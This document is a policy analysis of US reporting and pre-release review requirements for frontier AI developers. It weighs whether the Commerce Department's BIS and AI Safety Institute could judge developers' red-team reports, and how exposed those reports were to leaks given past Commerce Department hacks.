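The Trump administration had meanwhile chosen a formally voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) quotes the order's statement that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing or new law.

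Biden's 2023 order required developers to hand over information but, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out, did not encourage them to share the models themselves. Trump's order encourages developers to share their models, but sharing is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

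So far the developers most affected have cooperated. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of to everyone as it had planned. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report that the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8. The article argues that developers now treat the government's consent as necessary because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

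The White House disputes this. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, an official said that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have ignored the request without committing an offense under Executive Order 14409. But the administration had just shown that it could follow a refused request with an export letter. It sent that letter without consulting other agencies, and the BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A company deciding whether to cooperate would care more about the risk of such a letter than about the wording of the order.

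CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalized its framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by September. On October 13, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown. The phrase "de facto licensing" refers to this unpublished framework, not to the October 9 rules, which are closer to the 2023 reporting duty. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that those rules require AI companies to report and fix security incidents, with no stated penalty for refusing. AiSeek appears to be a news aggregator, so its details may be unreliable.

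### Too much power or too little

Critics of the 2023 order feared that reporting was the first step toward licensing. The Commerce adviser Saif Khan had tried to calm them, but their fear had some basis. A regulator that wants to license an industry must first find out who is in it, and the Senate bill S. 5616 reused the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for its own reviews.

Industry worries were sometimes narrower than this. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, did not claim that the reports would lead to licensing. It asked BIS not to focus on the concept of a "pause" in developing or deploying a model, arguing that companies' safety plans were changing and that it often made more sense to ask whether a company had put the right safeguards in place (SIIA, 2024). Its comment suggests that the January 2024 survey may have asked companies when they would stop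 work on a model. If so, officials would have learned what a company planned to do, but nothing in section 705 would have required the company to do it.

The best reply to the fear that reporting would lead to licensing is that Congress would have had to create the licensing power, and it did not. Later events also count against the idea that reporting leads to control. The government first forced a leading model offline seventeen months after Trump revoked the reporting requirement, and it used an export law that had never depended on that requirement. Not every developer opposes a power to refuse. Anthropic said in its statement objecting to the June letter that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

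The opposite complaint is that a duty to report was ineffective without a power to act. The calendar example supports this, since a company could still have released a model after officials learned that it helped people make biological weapons. The complaint is correct for a company determined to release its model.

It is less convincing for the cases in between. Officials might want a developer to accept a delay, strengthen a safeguard or give testers early access. A company may agree to most such requests, and officials who know the facts can make them more persuasively. Information would also have helped officials use the powers they had. An export letter needs a reason, and in June 2026 Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. Written test results from before the launch would have given both sides the same facts to discuss, although the department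 would still have needed someone who could understand them.

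## Whether the Commerce Department could judge what it was told

To use the test results developers reported, Commerce Department officials had to be able to understand them, check whether they were right, form an independent view of the model, and make a decision based on that view. BIS, which received the reports, could understand much of what developers sent and had legal powers to check it, but its survey office was not set up to test models. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), also in the department, could test models if developers agreed, but there is no public evidence that it received the reports.

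| Ability | BIS in 2024 | AISI in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a report | Good for plans, ownership and computing clusters, doubtful for test results | Good, if BIS shared the reports |
| Checking it | Power to demand records and sworn testimony, but few people to use it | Skilled staff, but no power to demand anything |
| Forming an independent view | No sign of any testing | Possible for models that developers agreed to share |
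| Turning the view into a decision | Warnings, advice to other agencies, export controls | Recommendations to the developer and the White House |

### The survey office at BIS

BIS is mainly an export control agency. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a congressional audit, counted 585 funded posts in fiscal year 2024, with 52 of them vacant at the end of the year. Export Administration, the part of BIS that reviews export licenses and runs the industry surveys, had 218 posts. That was one more than in 2013, although the number of license applications it processed grew by 53 percent over the following decade. Most of the bureau's new posts went to enforcement and to an office that deals with foreign technology in US supply chains.

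GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. BIS gave the auditors a March 2024 document that called for more technical experts, but did not provide the calculations behind it.

The survey team was small. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that justifies the surveys to the White House budget office, bases the government's costs on four mid-level employees, with at most three assessments running at once. BIS expected to survey about 28,000 companies a year. So few people could do this because the forms consist mostly of drop-down menus and check boxes. The filing calls open-ended questions "time-consuming and low-yield".

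Menus work well for counting employees or suppliers but badly for red-team tests, where the result depends on how the testers prompted the model and what they counted as success. Even the Software & Information Industry Association, which wanted shorter surveys, asked BIS to allow more explanatory answers. It pointed out, for example, that a developer may build safeguards partly into the model and partly into the product around it, so a question about the model alone would miss some of them.

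The 2025 filing lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among BIS's recent surveys. This is almost certainly the January 2024 survey. BIS says it usually delivers a final report 12 to 18 months after an agency asks for one. At that pace, a study begun in January 2024 would have been ready between January and July 2025. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which may be why no study of the AI industry appeared, though BIS never said publicly that it planned to publish one.

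### What BIS asked Congress for

In March 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for money to make the AI reports a permanent program. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) sought $5.6 million and three posts for section 4.2 of the order. All three posts were for trade and industry analysts, one of them senior. About $4.8 million, or 86 percent, was for outside contractors.

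In its funding request, BIS said it "must also obtain the necessary technical expertise", along with a team to check that companies complied and a secure way to collect their data repeatedly. It warned that without the money it could not carry out section 4.2 at all. That was an exaggeration, since BIS had sent out the survey two months earlier. Agencies also have an incentive to exaggerate when they ask for money. But the request is still good evidence that BIS did not expect its existing staff to manage the recurring analysis.

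In the same document, BIS proposed to cut $3.9 million from its contracts for section 705 surveys because of a spending cap, which would have left a net increase of only about $1.7 million for survey work. BIS said it would move to smaller, cheaper assessments, but the AI reports would have required a larger and more technical one every quarter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not get the increase in time. According to Public Knowledge (2025), a March 2025 law extended the 2024 funding arrangements through September, and by then the order had been revoked. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) sought the largest increase in its history, including 226 posts for export enforcement and 19 for specialized engineers to help control sensitive technologies.

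BIS already employed engineers, who reviewed license applications for advanced chips and other products. They could probably have judged a report on a computing cluster, because speed and networking are hardware questions. But neither license reviews nor industry surveys would have taught BIS staff how to judge a report that a model did not help novices make a pathogen.

### The AI Safety Institute

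AISI's expertise was closer to what judging the reports required. Commerce set it up inside NIST after Biden signed the order, and FedScoop reported that Congress gave it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. Slides by NIST (2024) describe a team that came from leading AI labs, universities and government and worked in San Francisco and Washington. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, AISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led OpenAI's language model alignment team. Critics saw such backgrounds as a conflict of interest, but this experience also meant that AISI's staff knew how developers test models.

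NIST wanted to expand this work. In a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz noted that NIST had asked for 33 more full-time-equivalent staff for AI research, standards and testing. AISI would have received only some of them, since the request covered all of NIST's AI work. Public Knowledge puts the increase NIST requested for its AI work at $47.7 million. According to NIST, its entire budget was to grow by only $38.5 million, so AI had priority over much else. But the March 2025 law extended the old funding.

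Cruz's letter is skeptical of the order, but it raises a reasonable question about whether the government had enough staff to carry it out. The White House had announced in April 2024 that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles across the government. Cruz asked who had done the work. He suspected that agencies were relying on a program that lets universities and nonprofits lend the government staff whose salaries they pay. Commerce had not told the committee how many of its employees worked on AI.

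NIST (2024) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024. By late October, the Commerce Department reported that AISI had tested one new model before its release.

On October 24, 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made AISI the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. Within 180 days, AISI had to try to test at least two leading models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful actions a model takes on its own, and a model's ability to build other dangerous models.

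The memorandum also required AISI to send the president a yearly report summarizing test results, stating whether it thought the developer needed to reduce any risk, and assessing how adequate the testing methods were. Other agencies would handle classified work. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid tests of models' ability to support cyberattacks, and the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, had the same time to try to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

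Most of this was a plan. The 180-day deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Trump took office. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) cited reports that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and concluded that AISI was "effectively done for". The institute survived under a new name, but the reported cuts show how quickly the department could have lost its main source of expertise.

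### Whether the reports reached AISI or the national laboratories

There is no public evidence that BIS passed a developer's report to AISI or a national laboratory. BIS probably had the legal authority to share the reports, so any obstacle would have been practical.

The national security memorandum came close to requiring BIS to share developers' test results with AISI. Agencies that "conduct or fund" safety tests of AI systems had to give AISI the results within 30 days. But developers ran and paid for the tests they reported, so BIS could reasonably have concluded that the duty did not apply. AISI's yearly report was to cover assessments "shared with" it, which would have allowed BIS to contribute but not required it to.

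The laboratories needed access to models more than they needed reports. The memorandum gave the Energy Department 30 days to complete its first nuclear evaluation once a model was available to it. It called for tests on the original model and, where appropriate, on versions modified to perform better, which a laboratory could not produce from a written description alone. The laboratories could still have used BIS's reports to learn which developers to approach and when their models would be ready.

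The public evidence suggests that the department had two separate channels, although BIS may have shared reports privately. BIS could compel companies to answer but had little expertise in AI testing, while AISI had that expertise but needed companies' consent.

### The argument that BIS could not act on the reports

The case against the reports as a safety measure runs as follows:

1. The most important item was the results of red-team tests.
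2. Developers chose, designed and ran those tests, and had a commercial interest in reassuring results.
3. An official can rely on a test result only after checking the method or repeating the test.
4. BIS had neither the experts to check the methods nor access to the models to repeat the tests.
5. AISI had experts and some access, but there is no evidence that it had the reports.

It follows that Commerce could not have acted soundly on what developers told it about danger.

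Suppose a developer asked 20 novices to plan the production of a pathogen, ten with access to its model and ten with only the internet. Four people with the model and two without it produced a workable plan. The developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant effect", because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 63 percent of the time even if the model made no difference. But the success rate doubled, and ten people per group are too few to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time.

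An ordinary industry analyst could have caught that problem using only statistics and the number of participants. Someone who has tested models before would also ask about two less obvious weaknesses. If the developer tested a version that refuses dangerous requests, the study would reveal little about what happens once someone gets around the refusals. If the testers prompted the model carelessly, a low score might reflect their effort more than the model's ability.

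The argument's weakest step is its claim that officials must check every result before relying on it. A developer has little reason to invent bad news about its own product, so if it reports that its model gives novices serious help with biological weapons, officials can reasonably believe it and act. They do need to check reassuring results. Under the order's interim wording, a developer could also report nothing because it had run no tests.

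The claim that the test results were the most important item is also disputable. The reports covered training plans, security measures, ownership of model weights and the location of clusters, and officials could understand most of this without evaluators. The argument is therefore a strong objection to using the reports to declare a model safe, but a much weaker one to using them to notice danger or to find out which companies to talk to.

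### Whether quarterly reports would have buried BIS in data

The Software & Information Industry Association warned that the survey could produce "an overwhelming volume of data" and so become less useful to BIS. The association proposed reporting once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and only on matters critical to national security.

The expected workload does not support the worry about volume. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, far fewer than the thousands involved in its other surveys, and they would have submitted 60 reports a year. BIS's budget request counted its three new posts as two full-time workers, who would together work about 4,160 hours a year. That is roughly 69 hours, or almost nine working days, per report. Contractors would have added to that time, and companies only had to report what had changed since their last report.

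The quality of the reports was a bigger problem than their number, and SIIA made stronger points about it. Developers count computing power in different ways, so two companies could report different figures for similar training runs. The association also said that the benchmarks BIS had collected were imperfect measures that companies could game, and that the science of testing for dangerous abilities was still young. Halving the number of reports would have solved none of these problems, but common definitions would have helped. The association suggested that BIS adopt the counting principles a group of leading developers had already agreed on.

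### Follow-up questions and borrowed experts

BIS could ask clarifying questions about a report and demand the original test records. In the pathogen example, an official could have asked how many people took part, how long they had, and whether the model had been refusing to help. Any of those answers could have changed how officials interpreted the result.

Section 705 also allows inspection of a company's "premises or property". BIS might have argued that a model is property, so its staff could test it without the developer's consent. No one appears to have tried this. A company could have replied that the power lets officials look at property, not operate it. Even if BIS had won that argument, it would have needed people who knew how to run the tests.

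Follow-up questions also depend on knowing what to ask, and BIS could have borrowed experts to help. It says it already conducts its surveys with help from experts in industry, universities and other agencies. It could have asked AISI to read the biology results or the National Security Agency to read the cyber results, and the staff-lending program that worried Cruz could have brought in specialists. Borrowing experts is the most convincing answer to the argument that BIS lacked evaluators, because it would have needed no new legal power.

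But in its 2025 filing, BIS promises not to share survey answers with anyone outside government except in aggregate, so it could not have sent a report to an outside testing group. Outside specialists would have had to join the government, at least temporarily, to read one.

GAO also found that BIS shared information poorly in its main work, export controls. Energy Department staff reviewing export licenses did not always know that BIS had written a report on the foreign buyer, because BIS kept those reports on a separate classified site. The audit did not cover AI reports, but if BIS handled them the same way, the Energy Department's nuclear experts might not have known they existed.

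Officials could use some of the information without expert help. If a developer had reported in April that it planned a very large training run for October, AISI would have had months to ask for access and prepare its tests. When a new company appeared on the list, officials would have learned that a developer they had never spoken to was building a frontier model. Voluntary agreements are least likely to provide that information, because they cover only companies that have already agreed to cooperate.

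### Proposals to make the reports checkable

In their comments on the proposed reporting rule, several nonprofits suggested ways for BIS to close the gap. They supported the rule and wanted it to require more detailed information.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) focused on the tests. METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It pointed out that BIS had left the order's four test subjects out of the rule's binding text, although they appear in the explanation that precedes it. METR asked BIS to restore them and to refer to NIST's draft guidance on misuse, which would have given companies a common starting point.

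METR also found a smaller flaw. The rule, like the order, covered measures to "improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model can help someone build a weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR proposed asking instead about measures to improve safety on the tests.

Its longest suggestion was a list of specific measurements that BIS could request. They included:

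- scores on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology;
- results on 40 professional-level hacking challenges;
- studies comparing people who had the model with people who did not, along with the participants' experience, the time they had, and whether the model had been trained to refuse;
- how often attackers got past the model's safeguards;
- a checklist of security measures, based on five levels defined by the research organization RAND.

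If every developer had reported the same measurements, a non-specialist could have spotted an outlier. If four companies reported that attackers succeeded about 30 percent of the time and a fifth reported 2 percent, BIS would have had a reason to ask the fifth how it ran its test. Asking developers for details of their methods would also have exposed the problems in the pathogen example. But developers would still have run every test themselves, and public test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. METR expected BIS to replace the tests as better ones appeared.

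Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, wanted the companies' employees to be able to tell BIS, anonymously or with protection from retaliation, if a report was inaccurate or misleading. It also wanted BIS to interview staff from several teams every quarter. An analyst who could not judge a test could then have asked the engineer who ran it whether the report described it fairly. Section 705 already allowed BIS to question people, so the interviews would have needed little new authority. A ban on retaliation would have been harder to base on a power to gather information, but Palisade accepted that an anonymous channel alone would still be useful.

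Palisade also proposed that companies fill in a short form, written for non-experts, giving the facts most important for defense, and that they forecast when they or others would reach certain dangerous abilities. Companies would have had five days to report a sudden advance with immediate security implications. In the earlier example, where tests revealed a biological weapons risk on December 20, BIS would have known by December 25 instead of February 14.

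The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also wanted employees and outside evaluators to be able to report, and asked BIS to request extra reports between quarters. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested tagging reports by subject so that BIS could send groups of them to the right agencies, and, more ambitiously, making BIS a clearing house that sorts reports before passing them on. This suited BIS's strengths, because a survey office can recognize a biology test and forward it without being able to judge it.

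The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* likewise asked for fuller reporting of red-team results and a confidential channel for workers. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule, so it is unknown whether any of these ideas would have worked.

### What evaluators could learn in 2026

By 2026 the department relied on access to models instead of compulsory reports. AISI, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let the government test models before and after release.

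Access to a model solves the main problem with developers' own test results, because the evaluator chooses the questions and sees the answers. But evaluators cannot learn from those answers how well the company guards the weights or what it will train next year. The agreements also depend on the developers' continued consent and on a stable institute. Axios noted that one CAISI director had reportedly been forced out after four days.

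Access also does not guarantee that officials will put their reasons in writing. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI when the department sent its June 2026 export letter, but the company says it received only verbal evidence of the problem.

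## The risk that the reports would leak

Officials could disclose a report lawfully, for example by passing it to another agency or by making a national defense determination under section 705(d). A leak happens when someone steals the information, passes it on without permission or releases it by mistake. Officials can limit what a lawful disclosure reveals. If the Under Secretary had warned the public that a model helped novices make a pathogen, the warning could have left out the prompts that produced the help, but a thief would have taken those too.

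None of the AI reports is publicly known to have leaked. But hackers broke into Commerce Department systems in 2006, 2020 and 2023, and the proposed reporting rule told companies to send their quarterly notices by email. Developers had good reason to worry about theft by foreign governments, and less reason to worry about the officials whom Senator Ted Cruz singled out.

### What a thief would have gained

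The order did not make developers hand over their models, so someone who stole every report would still have had no weights to run. The harm would have come from what the reports described:

| Information | Who would want it | What they could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training plans and cluster locations | Rival companies and foreign planners | Time a competing release, estimate US computing capacity, or choose sites to spy on or sabotage |
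| Defenses around model weights | Thieves, including foreign intelligence services | Plan a break-in around the weakest point |
| Red-team results | People seeking dangerous uses | Learn which model helps most with a weapon or cyberattack, and how its safeguards fail |

Some of this information would go out of date quickly. A plan for an October training run is worth little once the model is on sale, and a description of a company's defenses is useful until the company changes them. A prompt that gets a model to give dangerous instructions may stay useful longest, because the same trick can work on other companies' models.

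BIS's rules gave every survey answer the same protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recommended three levels in its comment on the proposed rule (MIRI, 2024). The highest level would cover the locations of model weights, the details of cybersecurity measures, and "algorithmic secrets", meaning methods that would let others build powerful systems faster. MIRI compared these secrets to weapons designs. The middle level would cover test results, which certain agencies could see but the public could not. The lowest level would cover general information that would do little harm if it leaked.

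Whether test results fit the middle level depends on how much detail they contain. A terrorist would learn very little from a statement that a model helped 12 of 100 testers. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked BIS in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) to collect the raw inputs and outputs of every red-team test. It argued that averages hide the worst cases. In its example, 100 biologists get an average of 10 percent more help from a model than from other sources, but ten of them get 20 percent more. Those ten transcripts are the ones that officials, and anyone trying to build a weapon, would most want to read. Raw transcripts therefore needed the highest level of protection.

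### One file on every leading developer

Each developer already held this information about itself, so BIS's copy created a second place to steal it from. To use invented figures, if each of 15 companies had a 2 percent chance of losing its information in a given year, and BIS had a 5 percent chance of losing its copies, each company's risk would rise to about 7 percent. The chance of all 15 losing their information in the same year would rise from practically zero to at least 5 percent.

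A thief who would accept any leading model's weights could also use the combined file to find the company that guards them worst, which no single company's records would reveal. METR proposed that every developer answer the same security checklist, which would have made the companies easier to compare for both BIS and a thief.

A thief who obtained several reports could also have combined them. If a developer reported that a cloud provider held its weights, and the provider reported where its clusters were, the thief could have narrowed down the buildings where the weights might be. Successive reports would have shown changes over time. If one company reported in July that it had fixed a security flaw, an attacker could have checked whether the other companies still had it.

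A leak of some of the reported information would have revealed less, because companies announce some of their largest clusters and a huge data center is hard to hide. The descriptions of security measures were the least public part of the reports. MIRI warned that leaking data about clusters would be a large security liability for the data centers.

### Collection by email

BIS acknowledged in its Federal Register notice that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Yet the draft regulation would have had companies email their quarterly notices to a single BIS address. The detailed answers would have followed in whatever form BIS prescribed, which might have been more secure. But the notices alone would have put the leading developers' plans for large training runs and clusters over the next six months in one mailbox.

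BIS may have chosen email because Congress had not given it the money it wanted for a secure collection system.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) objected to email in particular. It said senders commonly encrypt an attachment and then email the password separately. Anyone who gets into the recipient's mailbox can find both messages. SIIA did not say whether companies had returned the January 2024 survey this way.

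Palisade Research wanted employees of AI companies to send their safety concerns to the same mailbox. An intruder could then have learned which employees had complained about their employer, unless they had written anonymously.

### Commerce's record of break-ins

#### The 2006 intrusion at BIS

The earliest of these break-ins hit BIS itself. On July 13, 2006, its deputy under secretary was locked out of his computer after repeated failed attempts to get into his account. Staff traced the attempts to another BIS computer, which was also trying to contact suspicious internet addresses after office hours. By mid-August, investigators had found 32 infected BIS computers and one elsewhere in the department.

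David Jarrell, a Commerce security manager, gave this account at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2007. He testified that there was no evidence that the intruders had taken data, but this offers only limited reassurance. Investigators searched eight months of firewall logs and still could not tell when the intruders had first got in, and one infected computer appeared to be preparing files to send out when staff isolated it.

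After the hack, BIS had to replace hundreds of computers and turned off internet access, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department*. Its acting head, Mark Foulon, had written to staff that "Internet access in itself is a vulnerability that we cannot mitigate".

The hack of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the closest precedent for the AI reports, because BIS already held secrets that companies had to give it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier points out in *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked* (Schneier on Security) that makers of encryption hardware had to submit detailed designs to BIS to get an export license. He did not know whether the hackers had wanted or obtained those designs.

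#### The 2020 SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, suspected Russian hackers got into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in software from SolarWinds. One victim was NTIA, another Commerce agency. The hackers monitored NTIA staff's email for months, according to unnamed sources in KSL's *Sources*, a news report from that December. Krebs on Security (2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers broke into about three dozen NTIA accounts, including those of senior leaders.

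Ryan Higgins, the Commerce Department's chief information security officer, told the Senate that the department was among the first agencies to identify a possible compromise (*Statement of Ryan A. Higgins*, 2021). He said it alerted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within an hour of declaring a major incident. The recovery plan included moving more systems to the cloud.

#### The 2022 test

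In March 2022, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General tested how well the Office of the Secretary, the department's central management office, would notice an attack. Over six days, the testers carried out more than 70 hostile actions, such as running malicious commands and copying out data. According to the resulting report, *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023), the office's security team missed over 98 percent of these actions and did not respond when the testers removed more than 100,000 made-up personal records.

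Part of the cause was that the software meant to protect the office's laptops still had the manufacturer's default password, which the testers found as the first result of a web search. The office took 24 days to change it after the inspector general raised the problem. The inspector general blamed both the carelessness of the contractor that maintained the software and the office's poor supervision. BIS also planned to rely on contractors for the AI reports.

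The test did not cover BIS, and many Commerce bureaus run their own security teams, so it is better evidence of the department's standards than of BIS's defenses. The department accepted all the recommendations, but GAO noted in 2025 that several of the inspector general's cybersecurity recommendations to the department were still open.

#### The theft of Raimondo's email

The most serious case came to light in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the AI order. Hackers linked to China read the official and personal mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would soon be responsible for the AI reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that they had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021. With that key and a flaw in Microsoft's software,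 they could forge a login for almost any account on its Exchange Online email service.

The hackers first got into Commerce's email on June 6 and copied data on June 21. The department learned of this only when Microsoft called on June 23. The State Department had detected the same hackers a week earlier, because it paid Microsoft for a fuller log of mailbox activity and had written its own alerts. Commerce did not have the license for that log. Microsoft could not supply complete logs afterward, so Commerce could not fully determine what the hackers had taken.

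The board's review gives no count of the Commerce emails that the hackers took. The often-quoted figure of about 60,000 stolen emails refers to the State Department alone.

Commerce staff did not cause this theft, and the board blamed Microsoft's "cascade" of avoidable errors. But if BIS had kept its mailbox for AI developers' reports on the same service, the stolen key would have opened it. The hackers may also have had an interest in technology companies. Google's researchers found a link between at least one entity tied to the hackers and the group that broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009.

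### Insiders, industry ties and mistakes

A BIS employee with access to the reports could have leaked them without hacking. The survey team was small, so few people would have had a reason to open the files, and investigators would have had a short list of suspects. But an analyst could also have leaked information from memory, for example by telling a developer that its rival planned a training run three times larger, and investigators would have had little chance of proving it.

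Cruz raised a version of this concern in his July 2024 letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He wrote that some officials who might receive AI companies' proprietary data were "closely tied" to the companies that already dominated the industry. He named AISI's Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and Tantum Collins, a National Security Council staff member who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz also suspected that large technology companies were shaping policy through staff on loan to the government.

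Cruz's letter does not show that either official saw a report. Neither worked at BIS, and there is no public evidence that BIS passed the reports to AISI. Cruz also gave no example of an official misusing a company's data. A past job at a company is weak evidence of a current conflict of interest, since former employees may no longer gain from the company's success.

Concern about leaks is stronger for staff on loan, whose outside employer still pays them and expects them back. Critics of the order wanted to protect new companies, but most of those would have had nothing to report because the thresholds covered only the largest developers. A biased official was more likely to harm another large developer.

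BIS could have reduced this risk by barring former employees of one developer from reading its rivals' training plans. The Future of Life Institute similarly proposed that the companies report any financial or professional ties of the people who tested their models. But BIS would have lost expertise, because people who have worked at leading developers are among the best judges of a red-team report.

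A more ordinary danger was that someone would disclose secrets by mistake. In the Federal Register notice, BIS advised people commenting on the rule to black out business secrets on paper and scan the page, because readers can sometimes recover text from under a digital black box. It also said that it would treat a file as public, and post it online, unless its name began with the required letters. These instructions covered only comments, but BIS staff would also have had to black out text if they had released part of a report in response to a FOIA request.

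### Proposals to make the reports safer

The trade groups wanted BIS to settle these questions before it collected anything more. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule and provide a safer way than email to submit answers. SIIA suggested modeling the submission system on the web portal where software makers file security statements with CISA. It also wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system, control who could open them and make it hard to copy data out.

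A portal would have kept the reports out of email but not protected them once they arrived. The isolated store was the more useful idea, because a hacker who got into the department's email would not have reached the reports. BIS already knew how to isolate computers, because it had cut those used for its main work off from the internet after the 2006 break-in. Strict limits on access would also have helped against insiders. Publishing the protocols in detail, as CCIA seemed to want, could have helped an attacker, so a general description would have been wiser.

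Both associations and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted assurance that the reports would not be released under FOIA, and CCIA asked BIS to state in the rule that they were exempt. That statement would have strengthened companies' claims under Exemption 4, although only Congress can create a new exemption.

Only the proposal to collect less information caused real disagreement. SIIA and CCIA both asked for "data minimization", which means collecting no more than the purpose requires. This would reduce the risk because information that BIS does not have cannot be stolen from it.

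Several nonprofits wanted BIS to collect much more. The Future of Life Institute asked for a registry of large groups of advanced chips as well as the raw test data. MIRI's requests included recent security incidents, the people authorized to shut down a cluster, and details of employees who had recently left a developer, especially those with access to sensitive information. A foreign intelligence service could have used the details of former employees to find people to recruit. MIRI recognized the danger but argued that the sensitivity of the data should not excuse weak reporting.

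Section 705 offered a way to satisfy both sides, though neither proposed it. BIS could have used its inspection power to read the raw transcripts and staff lists at the developer's office and taken away only its conclusions, rather than demanding copies. The most dangerous material would have stayed with the developer, but inspections would have taken more staff time, which BIS did not have. The Future of Life Institute proposed a less demanding fallback, in which a company that could not share raw data would at least report the range and distribution of the results.

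### Reasons to think the reports were safe enough

The criminal penalties in section 705(d) would do little to stop a hacker working for another government.

They could also point out that BIS had handled license applications and survey answers for decades, and that companies kept supplying them. But a typical survey answer described one of many suppliers, and few thieves would want it. The AI reports were more like the encryption designs that BIS held in 2006, and in that case officials could say only that they had no evidence of a loss.

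The best argument against this concern is that nobody has reported a leak. When CCIA and SIIA asked for better security in October 2024, nearly nine months after the survey went out, neither mentioned one, although an example would have strengthened their case. Their silence is some evidence that companies knew of no leaks. It is weak evidence about theft by a foreign government, because the victim may not know about it, and Commerce did not itself detect the 2023 theft.

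The reports also stayed in federal files after the order ended. The training plans in them have lost most of their value, but a description of a company's security may still be partly accurate.

### More readers, more copies

To make full use of the reports, the government would have had to show them to people outside BIS, because the specialists in biology, nuclear weapons and hacking worked elsewhere. Each agency that received a copy would have been another place they could be stolen from. If each of five agencies had the same invented 5 percent chance of losing its copy in a year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 23 percent.

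The risk of a leak would have varied widely between agencies. In the 2023 theft, the State Department noticed the hackers but the Commerce Department did not, so a report's security would have depended on the least watchful agency that held it.

It made sense for BIS to share the reports selectively. If it had kept them to itself, it would have borne the risk of holding them and gained little from the test results. If it had sent complete reports to every interested agency, it would have spread descriptions of the companies' defenses to people who had no use for them. IAPS, the think tank that wanted BIS to act as a clearing house, also asked it to write clear criteria for who should receive what. MIRI's levels would have been a good starting point. BIS could have sent red-team results on biology to AISI while keeping the location of the weights to itself. For the most sensitive items, it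 could have invited experts to read the file in a secure room at BIS.

The voluntary review scheme of June 2026 raised the same problem. In July, the Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details and data on cyberthreats in federal systems could attract malicious actors. More agencies are involved than in 2023, since Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA, NIST and the Defense Department all had to help design the disclosure framework. Developers can protect themselves by declining to take part, which the 2023 order did not allow.

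A leak may also do more harm because reviewers get access to the models themselves. If reviewers use a model on the developer's servers, a break-in at an agency would expose the reviewers' notes and test results, but if the agency holds a copy of the weights, a thief could take the model.
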